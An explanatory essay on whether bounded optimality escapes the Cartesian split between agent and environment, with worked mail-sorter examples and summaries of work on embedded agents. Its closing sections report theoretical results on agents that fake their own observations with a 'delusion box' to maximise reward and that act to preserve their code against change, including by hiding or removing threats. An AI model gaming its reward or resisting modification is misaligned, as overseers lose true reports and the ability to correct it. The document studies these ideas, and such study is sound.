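# Does Bounded Optimality Escape the Split Between Agent and Environment?

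## What is bounded optimality, and what is the split between agent and environment?

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents, which are things that perceive their surroundings and act on them, such as robots or chess programs. An agent meets the standard if its program scores best among all the programs its machine can run, in the environments its designer has in mind. Artificial intelligence researchers were using the idea loosely by the mid-1980s, and Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defined it exactly in 1995.

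Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that a real machine has finite speed and memory, so only a finite set of programs can run on it, and one of these, or a small group of equals, does better than all the others. Bounded optimality takes that best program as its target. Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that would always have a solution. Under the older definition, an intelligent agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (utility is a number for how good an outcome is), which no machine can do even in chess.

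### Six definitions and a mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's running example is an automated mail sorter. A camera photographs the zip code on a letter, a program works out where the letter should go, and the machine drops it into one of several bins, or into a reject bin if the reading is too uncertain. A feeder then brings up another letter, chosen at random. If it arrives before the sorter has dealt with the previous one, the sorter jams.

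Definition 1 introduces the *agent function*. Write $\mathbf{O}$ for the set of percepts (what the agent can sense at one instant; for the sorter, a camera image) and $\mathbf{A}$ for the set of actions. The agent function $f$ assigns an action to every possible history of percepts up to time $t$:

$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

This describes only behaviour, like an endless table that lists a bin for each sequence of images. It doesn't specify how the entries are computed. An entry can also be a null action, which is what an outside observer sees while the sorter is still working on an image.

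In Definition 2, the *environment* $E$ consists of a set of states $\mathbf{X}$ with an initial state $X_0$, a transition function $f_e$, which gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a perceptual filter $f_p$, which gives the percept from the current state. For the sorter, a state is the letters in the feeder and the contents of the bins. The transition function moves a letter into a bin and brings up the next one, and the filter turns the letter under the camera into an image. The filter matters because an agent seldom perceives the whole state. The camera, for example, captures only one of the letters in the feeder. Russell and Subramanian keep time discrete and the environment deterministic for simplicity, and note that none of their results depends much on either choice.

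The *machine* $M$, which they call the architecture, arrives with Definition 3. It is a fixed interpreter that runs a program for a single time step:

$$M(l, i, o) = \langle i', a \rangle$$

The machine takes a program $l$, the current internal state $i$ (roughly, the contents of its working memory) and the current percept $o$, and outputs a new internal state $i'$ and an action $a$. The program must come from $\mathcal{L}_M$, the set of all programs that $M$ can run. A physical machine can execute only finitely many instructions in one step, so the program often doesn't reach a decision within a step, and the action is then null.

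Definition 4 joins these pieces into a loop, which *Provably bounded-optimal agents* writes as a set of equations. Leaving out the starting conditions, they are:

$$O(t) = f_p(X(t))$$

$$\langle I(t+1), A(t)\rangle = M(l, I(t), O(t))$$

$$X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))$$

The state of the world fixes the percept, the machine turns the percept and its memory into an action and a new memory, and the action changes the state of the world. Running $l$ on $M$ in this way produces one agent function, $Agent(l, M)$. The agent functions that some program can produce on $M$ form the set $Feasible(M)$, which excludes many agent functions. Feasibility is stricter than computability because a computable function only needs some program that eventually gives the right output, while a feasible one needs a program that gives it at the right moment on this machine. A table that routes every letter correctly the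 instant it comes into view might well be computable, but no program on the sorter's chip implements it.

What remains is the scoring. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each complete history of states. It belongs to the designer and stands outside both the agent and the environment; a program may contain a copy of it but need not. In the sorter's case a correctly delivered letter earns 1, a letter in the wrong bin earns 0, and a rejected letter earns some fixed amount that is no lower than 0. The value of a program is then the utility of the history that it brings about:

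$$V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))$$

$V(l, M, E)$ is the score given to everything that happens to the environment $E$ when the program $l$ runs on the machine $M$. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face assigns a probability $p(E)$ to each candidate and takes the weighted average, $V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum p(E)\,V(l, M, E)$.

The last two definitions differ only in the set they search. By Definition 5 a *perfectly rational* agent has the agent function with the highest value among all agent functions, with no regard to whether any machine could produce it. By Definition 6 a *bounded-optimal* agent has the program with the highest value among those its machine can run:

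$$l_{opt} = \mathrm{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

In a made-up example of the calculation, a designer must ship a letter sorter without knowing which of two offices will use it. With probability 0.6 it goes to an office that handles typed letters, and with probability 0.4 to one that handles handwritten letters. A sorter's score at an office is the share of letters it puts in the right bin.

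| Program (made up) | Typed office | Handwriting office | Value | Fits on the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for typed text | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 | yes |
| Network for handwriting | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | yes |
| Mixed network | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 | yes |
| Both specialists and a switch | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | no |

If these are all the candidates, the mixed network is bounded-optimal, even though it is not the best program in either office. The combined program would easily outscore it, but it needs more memory than the chip has, so it is not in $\mathcal{L}_M$. With a different chip, probabilities or scores, another program may be bounded-optimal. Bounded optimality is always relative to a machine, a set of environments and a utility function, all of which the designer supplies.

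Russell and Subramanian ran this kind of search on a simulated mail sorter. They took 40 neural networks that varied in speed, with the slower ones more accurate, and defined a program as a sequence of these networks. When the next letter arrives, the sorter acts on the best answer it has so far. At about six letters a minute, the rate where the sorter did best overall, the best sequence gained about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware, largely because the sorter rejects fewer letters when a quick network runs early.

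For anything richer, the definition guarantees only that a best program exists. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, far fewer of which play legal chess. One or more of those would score best under tournament conditions, but the two researchers do not identify which.

### Why programs and not actions

Economists and philosophers usually apply the word "rational" to actions: the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, given what the agent has perceived. But working out which action that is takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it will lose on time because the search takes perhaps $10^{50}$ times too long. In 1971 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed taking the time and effort of deliberation into account, so that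 the rational agent picks the best combination of thinking and acting. But picking the best computation is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by applying the standard to the program, which is what a designer controls. Programs produce both actions and computations, so a standard for programs never requires behaviour that no program could produce. A bounded-optimal mail sorter will misroute some letters, but it is still bounded-optimal if every other program on the same chip would do worse over the whole run of mail. Russell later argued that the phrase "rational action" makes no sense for a bounded system, because nobody can answer the question of what to do when working out what to do is impossible, and that we can only ask which configuration does best on average.

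### The player outside the game

In the equations of Definition 4, the program and the internal state appear only on the machine's line, and the state of the world appears only on the environment's lines. Only percepts pass from the environment to the machine, and only actions pass back. This separation is called the Cartesian split, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The channel of percepts and actions is called the interface. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the usual formal picture, in which the agent and the environment are two distinct Turing machines that each receive the other's output.

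Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the split in *Embedded Agency* with the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and the game can affect his brain only through what he sees on the screen.

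The mathematical model of such a player is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computation that Marcus Hutter devised. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over the programs $q$ that could be the environment, meaning those that would respond to the actions $a$ with exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. ($U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$, not utility.) A program of length $\ell(q)$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simple worlds count for more. Using the alternating maxima and sums, AIXI plans ahead to the final step $m$ and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Every environment in the sum is computable and AIXI is not, so AIXI cannot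 be part of any world that it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept this description in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". Percepts change what it does, but no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that turns percepts into actions.

AIXI is an extreme case of a common assumption, that agent and environment are cleanly separated and interact through fixed channels. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this assumption as typical of single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The paper also shows an easy way to break it by adding a second AIXI to the first one's world. That world is then no longer among the environments the first AIXI considers, so theorems that assume the true world is among them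 no longer apply.

### Agents inside the world

A human being has no such border. The atoms inside a person are the same kind as the atoms outside. Arbital points out that certain mushrooms change how people think, and that an anvil dropped on someone's head destroys the brain that would have sensed it. An agent like this is called embedded because it is part of the world it acts on and subject to the same laws. Some formal work takes this idea literally. For example, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.

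Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, whose game is real life, to show what goes wrong with the usual theories. Alexei can compare button presses by what each would produce, because the game takes them as input. Emmy has no such function to call, because her decision is itself part of the world she is in. Since she will take only one action in the end, it is unclear what it means for the others to have been worse. Her choice may also enter the world in more than one place, because a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it or good predictions of it, and her choice can then bear on events other than through her own physical actions.

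Emmy's model of the world must also fit inside the world. She is smaller than her surroundings, so she cannot store even one exact hypothesis about them, let alone a list of every possibility. An exact model would also have to include her, and therefore itself. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts from a list of hypotheses that includes the true one and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, guarantees start to fail. An agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of simple quantities such as an average may be arbitrarily bad.

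Finally, Emmy is made of parts that can change. She can improve herself or build a successor, but she then needs some assurance that the more capable result will still pursue her goals. Her parts can also work against each other. For example, a subsystem whose only job is to make money may undermine the goals the money was meant to serve. Demski and Garrabrant group these difficulties into four research problems (decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment) and warn that the four are closely connected.

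Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because an embedded agent faces problems different in kind from those AIXI faces. They accept an idealisation that nobody can run if it sheds light on agents that do run. Russell and Subramanian, by contrast, objected to perfect rationality because nothing can run it. An agent can meet either objection without meeting the other. One descendant of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter discuss with approval, is on the same level of computability as its environment, but its computation is still unlimited. Bounded optimality limits the computation but keeps the machine separate from its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore classes bounded optimality with measures for agents that interact with an external world, and proposes a measure for agents that the world itself computes.

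The way designers rank programs, by running each one in the same environment to see which does best, raises a further doubt. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that anyone who can swap agents in and out of a problem has already carved the universe into an agent-shaped hole and everything else, "which is most of the work". The question is whether a standard that ranks whole programs on a fixed machine can guide the design of agents that the world can damage, copy and rebuild, or whether it gives definite answers only because it treats the machine as separate from the world.

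## Which parts of the split does bounded optimality remove, and which does it keep?

Bounded optimality removes two assumptions from the Cartesian split and keeps almost everything else. The first, which perfect rationality and AIXI both make, is that the world stays the same while the agent computes its decision, however long that takes. The second is that the agent must be large enough to hold a model of its whole world.

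### Thinking takes time

In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment keeps changing while the program computes. The transition function $f_e$ needs an action at every time step, so the machine outputs one whether or not the program has finished. Suppose a mail sorter's network needs three steps to read a zip code. At steps 0 and 1 the machine outputs the null action, which $f_e$ takes as input like any other action, and the feeder carries the next letter a little closer each time. The letter being sorted drops into a bin only at step 2. Some programs instead repeat their previous action while they compute, like a robot that keeps walking while it plans. In both cases an action may be a response to something the agent perceived many steps earlier.

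A chess program that searches every line of play to the end computes the best move in every position but loses on time. In tournament chess, a player loses when a small flag on their clock drops. The fallen flag is a percept like any other, and the perfectly rational agent function of Definition 5 would play so as to avoid seeing it. The searching program doesn't implement that function, because it keeps outputting null actions even after the flag falls. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer can implement it against a population of grandmasters.

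They also work through a smaller example with numbers. An agent has three decision rules, and each rule takes some seconds to run and then recommends an action of a certain quality, which is the reward the action would bring on average:

- $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds
- $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds
- $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds

A program is a sequence of rules. A deadline arrives at some moment between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. A special percept announces it, and the agent then takes the action recommended by the best rule that has finished. If none has finished, it earns nothing. Write $T_i$ for the time at which the $i$-th rule in the sequence finishes, $Q_i$ for the best quality available by then, and $P_d(t)$ for the probability that the deadline has come by time $t$. The value of a sequence $s$ of $m$ rules is

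$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} [P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)]\,Q_i$$

where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1. Each term is the probability that the deadline falls after rule $i$ has finished and before the next one has, times the best quality in hand during that gap. For all three rules in order, the first finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The third would finish at 14, after the last possible deadline, so it never contributes:

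$$V(r_1r_2r_3) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.7 = 0.25$$

The same arithmetic gives the values of the other programs.

| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ alone | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $r_3$ alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| $r_1$ then $r_2$ | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $r_1$ then $r_3$ | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

If computation took no time, $r_3$ would be the obvious choice and would earn 0.7 every time. On this machine it earns 0.21 on average, less than the mediocre $r_2$, because seven times out of ten the deadline arrives before it has finished. No sequence earns more than 0.25 on average, and several earn that much. Running $r_1$ before $r_2$ provides a poor answer during three seconds when there would otherwise be none, but delays the better answer by two seconds. The gain and the loss are both 0.06.

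The best program also depends on what the designer knows about the deadline. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline is known in advance, the best program is the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If the deadline is known to be 10 seconds, that rule is $r_3$, worth 0.7, and if it is known to be 6 seconds, the rule is $r_2$, worth 0.5. By contrast, optimal control theory, which studies how to steer physical systems, treats the controller as if it computed its responses instantly.

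Under bounded optimality, thinking has consequences only through the delay it causes. Two programs that take the same actions at the same moments always score the same, even if one drains the sorter's battery twice as fast. The function $f_e$ receives only the action and the previous state, so the extra drain cannot affect the environment. Orseau and Ring point out that an embedded agent necessarily affects its surroundings by computing at all, and bounded optimality captures one such effect, the passing of time.

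### The agent can be smaller than its world

AIXI has to be larger than any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant count this among the marks of "dualistic" agents, along with a tendency not to reason about themselves. A bounded-optimal agent doesn't have to be larger than its environment, which can be any size. The mail sorter needs no model of the postal system or of the people who write the letters. It only needs to do better than the other programs that fit on its chip.

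Bounded optimality moves the work of comparing programs across whole environments from the agent to the designer. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) make this explicit in *Computational Rationality*, where they apply bounded optimality to psychology. They describe a person as a machine with limits, such as noisy perception or a small memory, work out which program would be best for that machine, and compare its behaviour with what people do. In a task where someone has to say whether a faint signal was present, the possible programs are different thresholds for answering yes, and the utility is the payoff for hits and false alarms. Lewis and his colleagues use the optimising as a theorist's tool and don't claim that the person does any of it.

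### What stays outside the world

The definitions keep at least five parts of the split.

The interpreter in Definition 3 takes neither the time nor the state of the world as input, so the machine never changes. The chip runs at the same speed however hot the room gets, and nothing the program does can get it a faster one.

Only percepts and actions cross the boundary between agent and environment, because Definitions 2 and 4 provide no other channel. A designer can make these channels as wide as necessary by adding cameras and arms, but cannot add another kind of influence.

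In Definition 2, $f_e$ takes neither the program $l$ nor its internal state $i$ as an input, so the environment cannot read or directly alter either one. It can affect the agent's memory only through percepts, and the program determines how each percept changes that memory. For example, when a new letter appears under the camera, the sorter's program updates its internal state. But if a voltage spike flips a bit in the sorter's memory, no choice of $f_e$ can represent that as a change to $i$.

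Utility depends only on the history of environment states, so it can't include a designer's preference that the program stay intact or reach its answers honestly unless the difference affects those states.

Finally, someone outside the loop chooses the program before it starts. Definition 6 takes the maximum over $l$ once, with probabilities $p(E)$ that are the same for every $l$. This can matter when the choice of program affects where the agent ends up. In the earlier made-up example, the designer's best choice was the mixed network, worth 0.79. Now suppose that offices read the label on the box, and that a sorter labelled "for typed mail" goes to a typed-mail office with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. The typed-text network is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895 and beats the mixed network. This calculation uses a probability $p(E \mid l)$ that depends on the program, but Definition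 6 has only $p(E)$. The designer could partly capture the effect by modelling a trial period in which offices watch what the sorter does, because actions are allowed to affect the environment. But Definition 6 can't represent an office that responds to the program itself, as a predictor who had read its code would.

The probabilities are also fixed in a second sense. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the environment a program is adapted to from the one in which somebody later observes it. A program that is bounded-optimal for the first can perform badly in the second, and it is still optimal under the definition.

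Russell and Subramanian's theorems about deadlines assume a sharper separation between agent and environment than their definitions do. The theorems cover "episodic" environments, where each final action ends an episode and the world resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The letters that a sorter receives tomorrow therefore don't depend on how it sorted today's. Under the general definitions, an action can change everything that follows. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent that learns may alter the distribution of its own future episodes, and that little was known about learning in such cases.

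### Comparison with AIXI

Orseau and Ring compare the two ideas using Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which is based on AIXI. The measure scores a policy by its expected total reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, and AIXI has the highest score by construction. Orseau and Ring note that an agent built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act.

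| | AIXI | Bounded-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every policy that a computer could approximate given unlimited time | Every program that the machine can run |
| Thinking | Free, because the world waits | Each step of thinking is a step of the world |
| Memory | Unlimited | Whatever the machine has |
| Environments | All computable ones, with simpler ones weighted more | Those the designer chooses, with the designer's probabilities |
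| Score | Reward that arrives as part of the percept | Utility of the history of environment states |
| Who optimises | The agent, at every step | The designer, once, before the start |
| What crosses the boundary | Percepts and actions | Percepts and actions |
| Can the world alter the agent's workings? | No | No |

An agent whose reward arrives through its senses could score well by interfering with them, for instance by holding a picture of a correctly sorted tray in front of the camera. This trick earns nothing under Russell and Subramanian's definition, because the letters are still in the wrong bins. Orseau and Ring's restatement of bounded optimality instead assigns utility to the history of actions and observations, which removes this protection.

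The difference in environments matters less than it seems, since a designer can choose all computable environments and weight them by simplicity. Orseau and Ring do this by combining Legg's measure with bounded optimality. Their agent is as general as AIXI but has a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. The first three rows of the table then follow bounded optimality, the fourth follows AIXI, and the last two do not change. Orseau and Ring say that the combined agent still does not account for an environment that can read its memory or write to it.

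### Is the agent immortal?

Orseau and Ring describe the agent in traditional reinforcement learning as immortal, with resources that don't depend on those of its environment. The agent in Russell and Subramanian's equations fits this description, because the loop in Definition 4 runs for every time step and no state of the world can stop the machine.

A designer can still represent death well enough to rank programs. Suppose a cleaning robot can take a shortcut past an open staircase. The shortcut earns 10 points a day and the long way round earns 8, but each day on the shortcut carries a 5% chance of a fall that wrecks the robot. The designer adds a "wrecked" state to the environment, in which the robot's actions have no effect and it earns no points. Over 100 days, the program that takes the long way earns 800 points, while the shortcut program expects only about 189. Formally, the wrecked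 robot's machine is still running, but the score is the same as if it had stopped, because utility depends only on the environment. So bounded optimality can favour programs that avoid being destroyed, as long as the designer has foreseen the danger and written it into $f_e$.

This workaround covers only harm that cuts an agent off from the world. It doesn't cover a robot that survives the fall with a damaged memory and keeps acting, because its later actions would come from an internal state that the program never produced.

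There is still a good case that bounded optimality and embedded agency are closely related. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to act before it has thought everything through. The deadline example gives an exact account of how to act well under the second of these limits. AIXI gives no such account, because it has no notion of running out of time.

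## What happens if the world can read or change the program's memory?

Suppose a designer has two programs for the mail sorter, which must sort 100 letters. Program F earns 0.5 per letter on average but runs the chip hot, and after each letter there is a 5% chance that the heat permanently ruins the sorter's memory. Program S earns 0.4 per letter and never overheats. In Russell and Subramanian's equations, heat cannot affect the memory, so F scores 50, S scores 40, and F is bounded-optimal.

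Once the damage counts, F sorts the first letter for certain, the second with probability 0.95, the third with probability $0.95^2$, and so on. Its value is

$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{99}) = 0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^{100}}{0.05} \approx 9.9$$

S is still worth 40. More mail would hardly help F, because this sum stays below 10 no matter how many letters arrive.

Adding a "wrecked" state to the environment, as with the cleaning robot, doesn't help here. The robot fell because of an action, but the heat comes from computing, which is not an input to the transition function $f_e$.

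### Sending the memory through the interface

The 1995 definitions can still represent the damage if the designer widens the interface. Russell and Subramanian don't propose this; it is an inference from their Definitions 2 to 4. Each action now carries a copy of the program's memory along with the physical action, and each percept carries the memory back as the world has left it, along with the camera image. Write $J(t)$ for the copy that goes out and $I(t+1)$ for the memory that comes back:

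$$\langle J(t), A(t)\rangle = M(l, I(t), O(t))$$

$$\langle I(t+1), X(t+1)\rangle = f_e(J(t), A(t), X(t))$$

In the original equations, the machine's output was the next memory. Now $f_e$ takes that output and determines which memory the program starts the next step with. After each letter that F sorts, $f_e$ returns the memory intact with probability 0.95 and blank with probability 0.05. For this to work, the memory must contain some trace of the heat, such as a count of the operations the chip performed in the last step, because $f_e$ still has no direct access to the computing.

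The machine must also keep no internal state between steps, or a program could store a backup there that heat can't affect. A reader's comment under *How to disentangle the past and the future*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests a similar setup, in which memory is part of the environment and the agent gets extra actions for reading and writing it. The comment adds that the agent then needs either a single action that reads and responds at once, or a little memory of its own to hold what it has just read. The equations above use the first option, since each percept contains the whole memory and the machine works on it within the same step.

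With the wider interface, a designer can compare defences against damage. A third made-up program, F2, is F with a spare copy of its memory. Maintaining the spare takes time, so F2 earns only 0.48 per letter. The heat ruins each copy independently with probability 0.05, and F2 restores a ruined copy from the intact one before the next letter. It fails only if it loses both copies at once, which happens with probability 0.0025 per letter.

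| Program (made up) | Value over 100 letters, narrow interface | Value over 100 letters, wide interface |
|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 9.9 |
| F2 | 48 | 42.5 |
| S | 40 | 40 |

The spare copy makes F2 the best of the three programs when the interface is wide, but it wastes time when the interface is narrow.

If the world can read or change the program's memory, the interface no longer separates the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant describe a dualistic agent as one with "only set interactions" between itself and its environment, but here the environment can change the agent's memory in any way. The program receives its memories in the same way as its camera images, and either may be false. The designer also has to model the inside of the chip as part of the world, which the original definition made unnecessary. Only the program's code and the interpreter remain out of the environment's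 reach, and the environment can change the code too if the designer stores it in memory and lets the interpreter run whatever comes back.

A small machine can also benefit from losing this protection. A sorter that chalks a cross on a full bin no longer has to remember that the bin is full. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its reinforcement learning experiments, agents that could see spatial paths needed less memory to learn a good policy. A program writes and reads notes like the chalk cross through its ordinary actions and observations, so bounded optimality already covers them. The best program for a chip with little memory may perform better in a world that the chip can write on.

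### Orseau and Ring's space-embedded agent

Orseau and Ring put the code into the world as well. They call the result a space-embedded agent, and write $\pi_t$ for its policy at step $t$, which is its code and memory taken together. Each step goes as follows:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ produces an ordinary action $a'_t$ and a candidate for the next policy, $\pi'_{t+1}$.
2. The environment takes in both, and produces an ordinary observation $o'_t$ and the actual next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$.
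3. The actual policy runs at the next step, however little it resembles the candidate.

The candidate might be the current policy with a note added about the last letter. The environment might return it unchanged, garble it, or replace it. Engineers are part of the environment, so a software update counts as a replacement. Orseau and Ring point out that a space-embedded agent, unlike AIXI, can in principle predict such an update.

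The value of a policy is the sum, over everything that could happen next, of the probability of each outcome times its worth:

$$V(\pi_t, ao_{\prec t}) = \sum_{a_t = \langle a'_t, \pi'_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(a_t \mid o'_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t = \langle o'_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{\prec t}a_t)\,[\gamma_t u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})]$$

Here $ao_{\prec t}$ is the history of actions and observations before step $t$, $\rho$ is the probability of what the environment returns, $u$ is utility, and $\gamma_t$ is a weight for each step that keeps the total finite. The equation treats $a_t$ and $o_t$ as whole packages and never needs their parts separately. Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent and the environment need no protocol for exchanging actions and observations. The environment can write a camera image straight into the agent's memory, and it can read the chosen bin from there.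 The observation is then simply the next policy, and the action is simply the candidate:

$$V(\pi_t, \pi\pi'_{\prec t}) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\,[\gamma_t u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, \pi\pi'_{1:t})]$$

The overheating sorter fits this pattern. With $n$ letters left and equal weight on each, F equals 0.5 for the next letter, plus 0.95 times its value with $n-1$ letters left, plus 0.05 times zero. One letter is therefore worth 0.5, two 0.975, three about 1.43, and a hundred about 9.9.

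As in bounded optimality, the optimal agent in this framework is the starting policy $\pi_1$ with the highest value, so a designer still chooses once and lets events run. But utility now depends on the history of policies and candidates, so a designer can reward a program for staying intact, which isn't possible with Russell and Subramanian's utility over environment states. The framework also drops the bound. Orseau and Ring set aside limits on time and memory at this stage and have an outside device with infinite power compute each policy's output instantly. The world can therefore corrupt the sorter's code but cannot slow it down, whereas the widened 1995 version limits the program's speed but doesn't let the world change its code. A designer could include both effects by putting a time limit on each step of the space-embedded agent, but Orseau and Ring instead go on to let the environment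 do the computing.

### An environment that singles out one program

Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. This is because for any agent $\pi$, there is an environment that reads the agent's code and gives a reward of 0 at every step if the code is $\pi$ and 1 at every step otherwise.

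The narrow interface excludes such an environment, because under it any program that acts exactly like $\pi$ earns what $\pi$ earns. If the environment can read the code, two sorters that put every letter into the same bin at the same moment can earn different amounts, one 0 and the other 1, even if they differ only in an instruction that never runs.

This rules out an agent that is best everywhere, but bounded optimality doesn't require one. For a given machine and given probabilities of environments, some program still has the highest average score. If a designer gives the hostile environment a probability of 0.01, $\pi$ loses at most 0.01 of the available reward on average and may still have the highest score. However, Russell and Subramanian define a program's value as the value of its agent function, $V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E)$, and this equation fails when the environment can respond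 to the text of $l$. Agent functions then no longer determine scores, so the designer has to compare the programs themselves.

### Mortality and delusion

Orseau and Ring reached the space-embedded agent through three companion papers, each of which drops part of the usual separation between agent and environment. The agents in these papers are variants of AIXI with unlimited computation, so the results apply to ideal agents and have little bearing on what could run on a small chip.

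*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers agents that can modify their own code, in an environment that can read an agent's description but cannot change it. It compares agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions, or knowledge. Each is tested with the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of an extremely high reward to an agent that makes itself unable to do anything but a default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If it was mistaken about the offer, it is left with a very low payoff and no way to recover. The agent becomes mortal in the sense that its code can change into something that no longer pursues its utility.

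AIXI's mathematics already includes something like death, because the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to receiving no percept.

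If an agent stops scoring when it dies, the zero point of the scale matters. Suppose the designer of the overheating sorter counts losses instead of gains, so that F loses 0.5 per letter, S loses 0.6, and a ruined sorter loses nothing. F now ends with about −9.9 and S with −60, and F wins because it breaks early. Russell and Subramanian's utility can avoid this problem because it scores the history of the environment, which continues after the sorter fails. The designer can then penalize each letter that piles up unsorted.

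The second paper adds a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to change what it observes. For a sorter whose reward arrives through its camera, the box could be the picture of a neatly sorted tray. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argue that three of the four agents would use it:

- The reward seeker sets its reward to the maximum. If it earns an average of $\bar r$ honestly, it uses the box at the latest when it gives the box's existence a probability above $1/(2 - \bar r)$. For an agent that earns 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
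- The goal seeker fakes the observations that would show success, if faking them takes fewer steps than achieving them.
- The prediction seeker feeds itself a sequence so simple that it never makes a mistake.

The knowledge seeker does not use the box consistently, because it would learn nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it wrote itself.

A program gains nothing from the delusion box under Russell and Subramanian's utility, because that utility counts the letters in the bins. Building the same protection into an agent is harder. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that the agent compute its utility from its model of the environment. The paper concedes that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, such as drying its hair with a pistol that it has modelled as a hair dryer.

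Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's code. A reward seeker with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if its code changes. They argue that in a simplified case, where the code can change only into that of a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, the optimal reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. The goal seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction seeker has a dilemma, because the box blinds it to the dangers it needs to avoid. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

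The goal of surviving makes an agent timid. In one environment that Ring and Orseau describe, an action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it never finds out if the action later becomes harmless. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems, and the match between reward seeking and survival depends on the simplified case.

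### False memories

In the third paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. They ask whether an agent with infinite computing power could detect this, and sometimes it can. For example, a deterministic agent that sorts images into bins can work out which bin it would have chosen for each image it remembers. If its memory records a different bin, the memory is false.

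But an environment can forge a history that passes this check. It lets the memory grow by some number of steps, deletes the most recent half of those steps, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. If each round is 10 letters, then after 1,000 letters the sorter remembers 500 and the environment has tampered with its memory 100 times, but every action in that memory is still one the sorter would have taken.

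A reliable watch would expose this trick, since the sorter would know that 1,000 letters had passed. Orseau and Ring argue that the reward seeker and the prediction seeker remain easy to fool even with a watch. In some environments these agents' behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so the environment can prepare complete false histories and switch between them forever. The knowledge seeker's actions never become predictable, and Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can fool it only finitely many times. They admit that this last argument does not rule out a forgery made by rearranging the true history.

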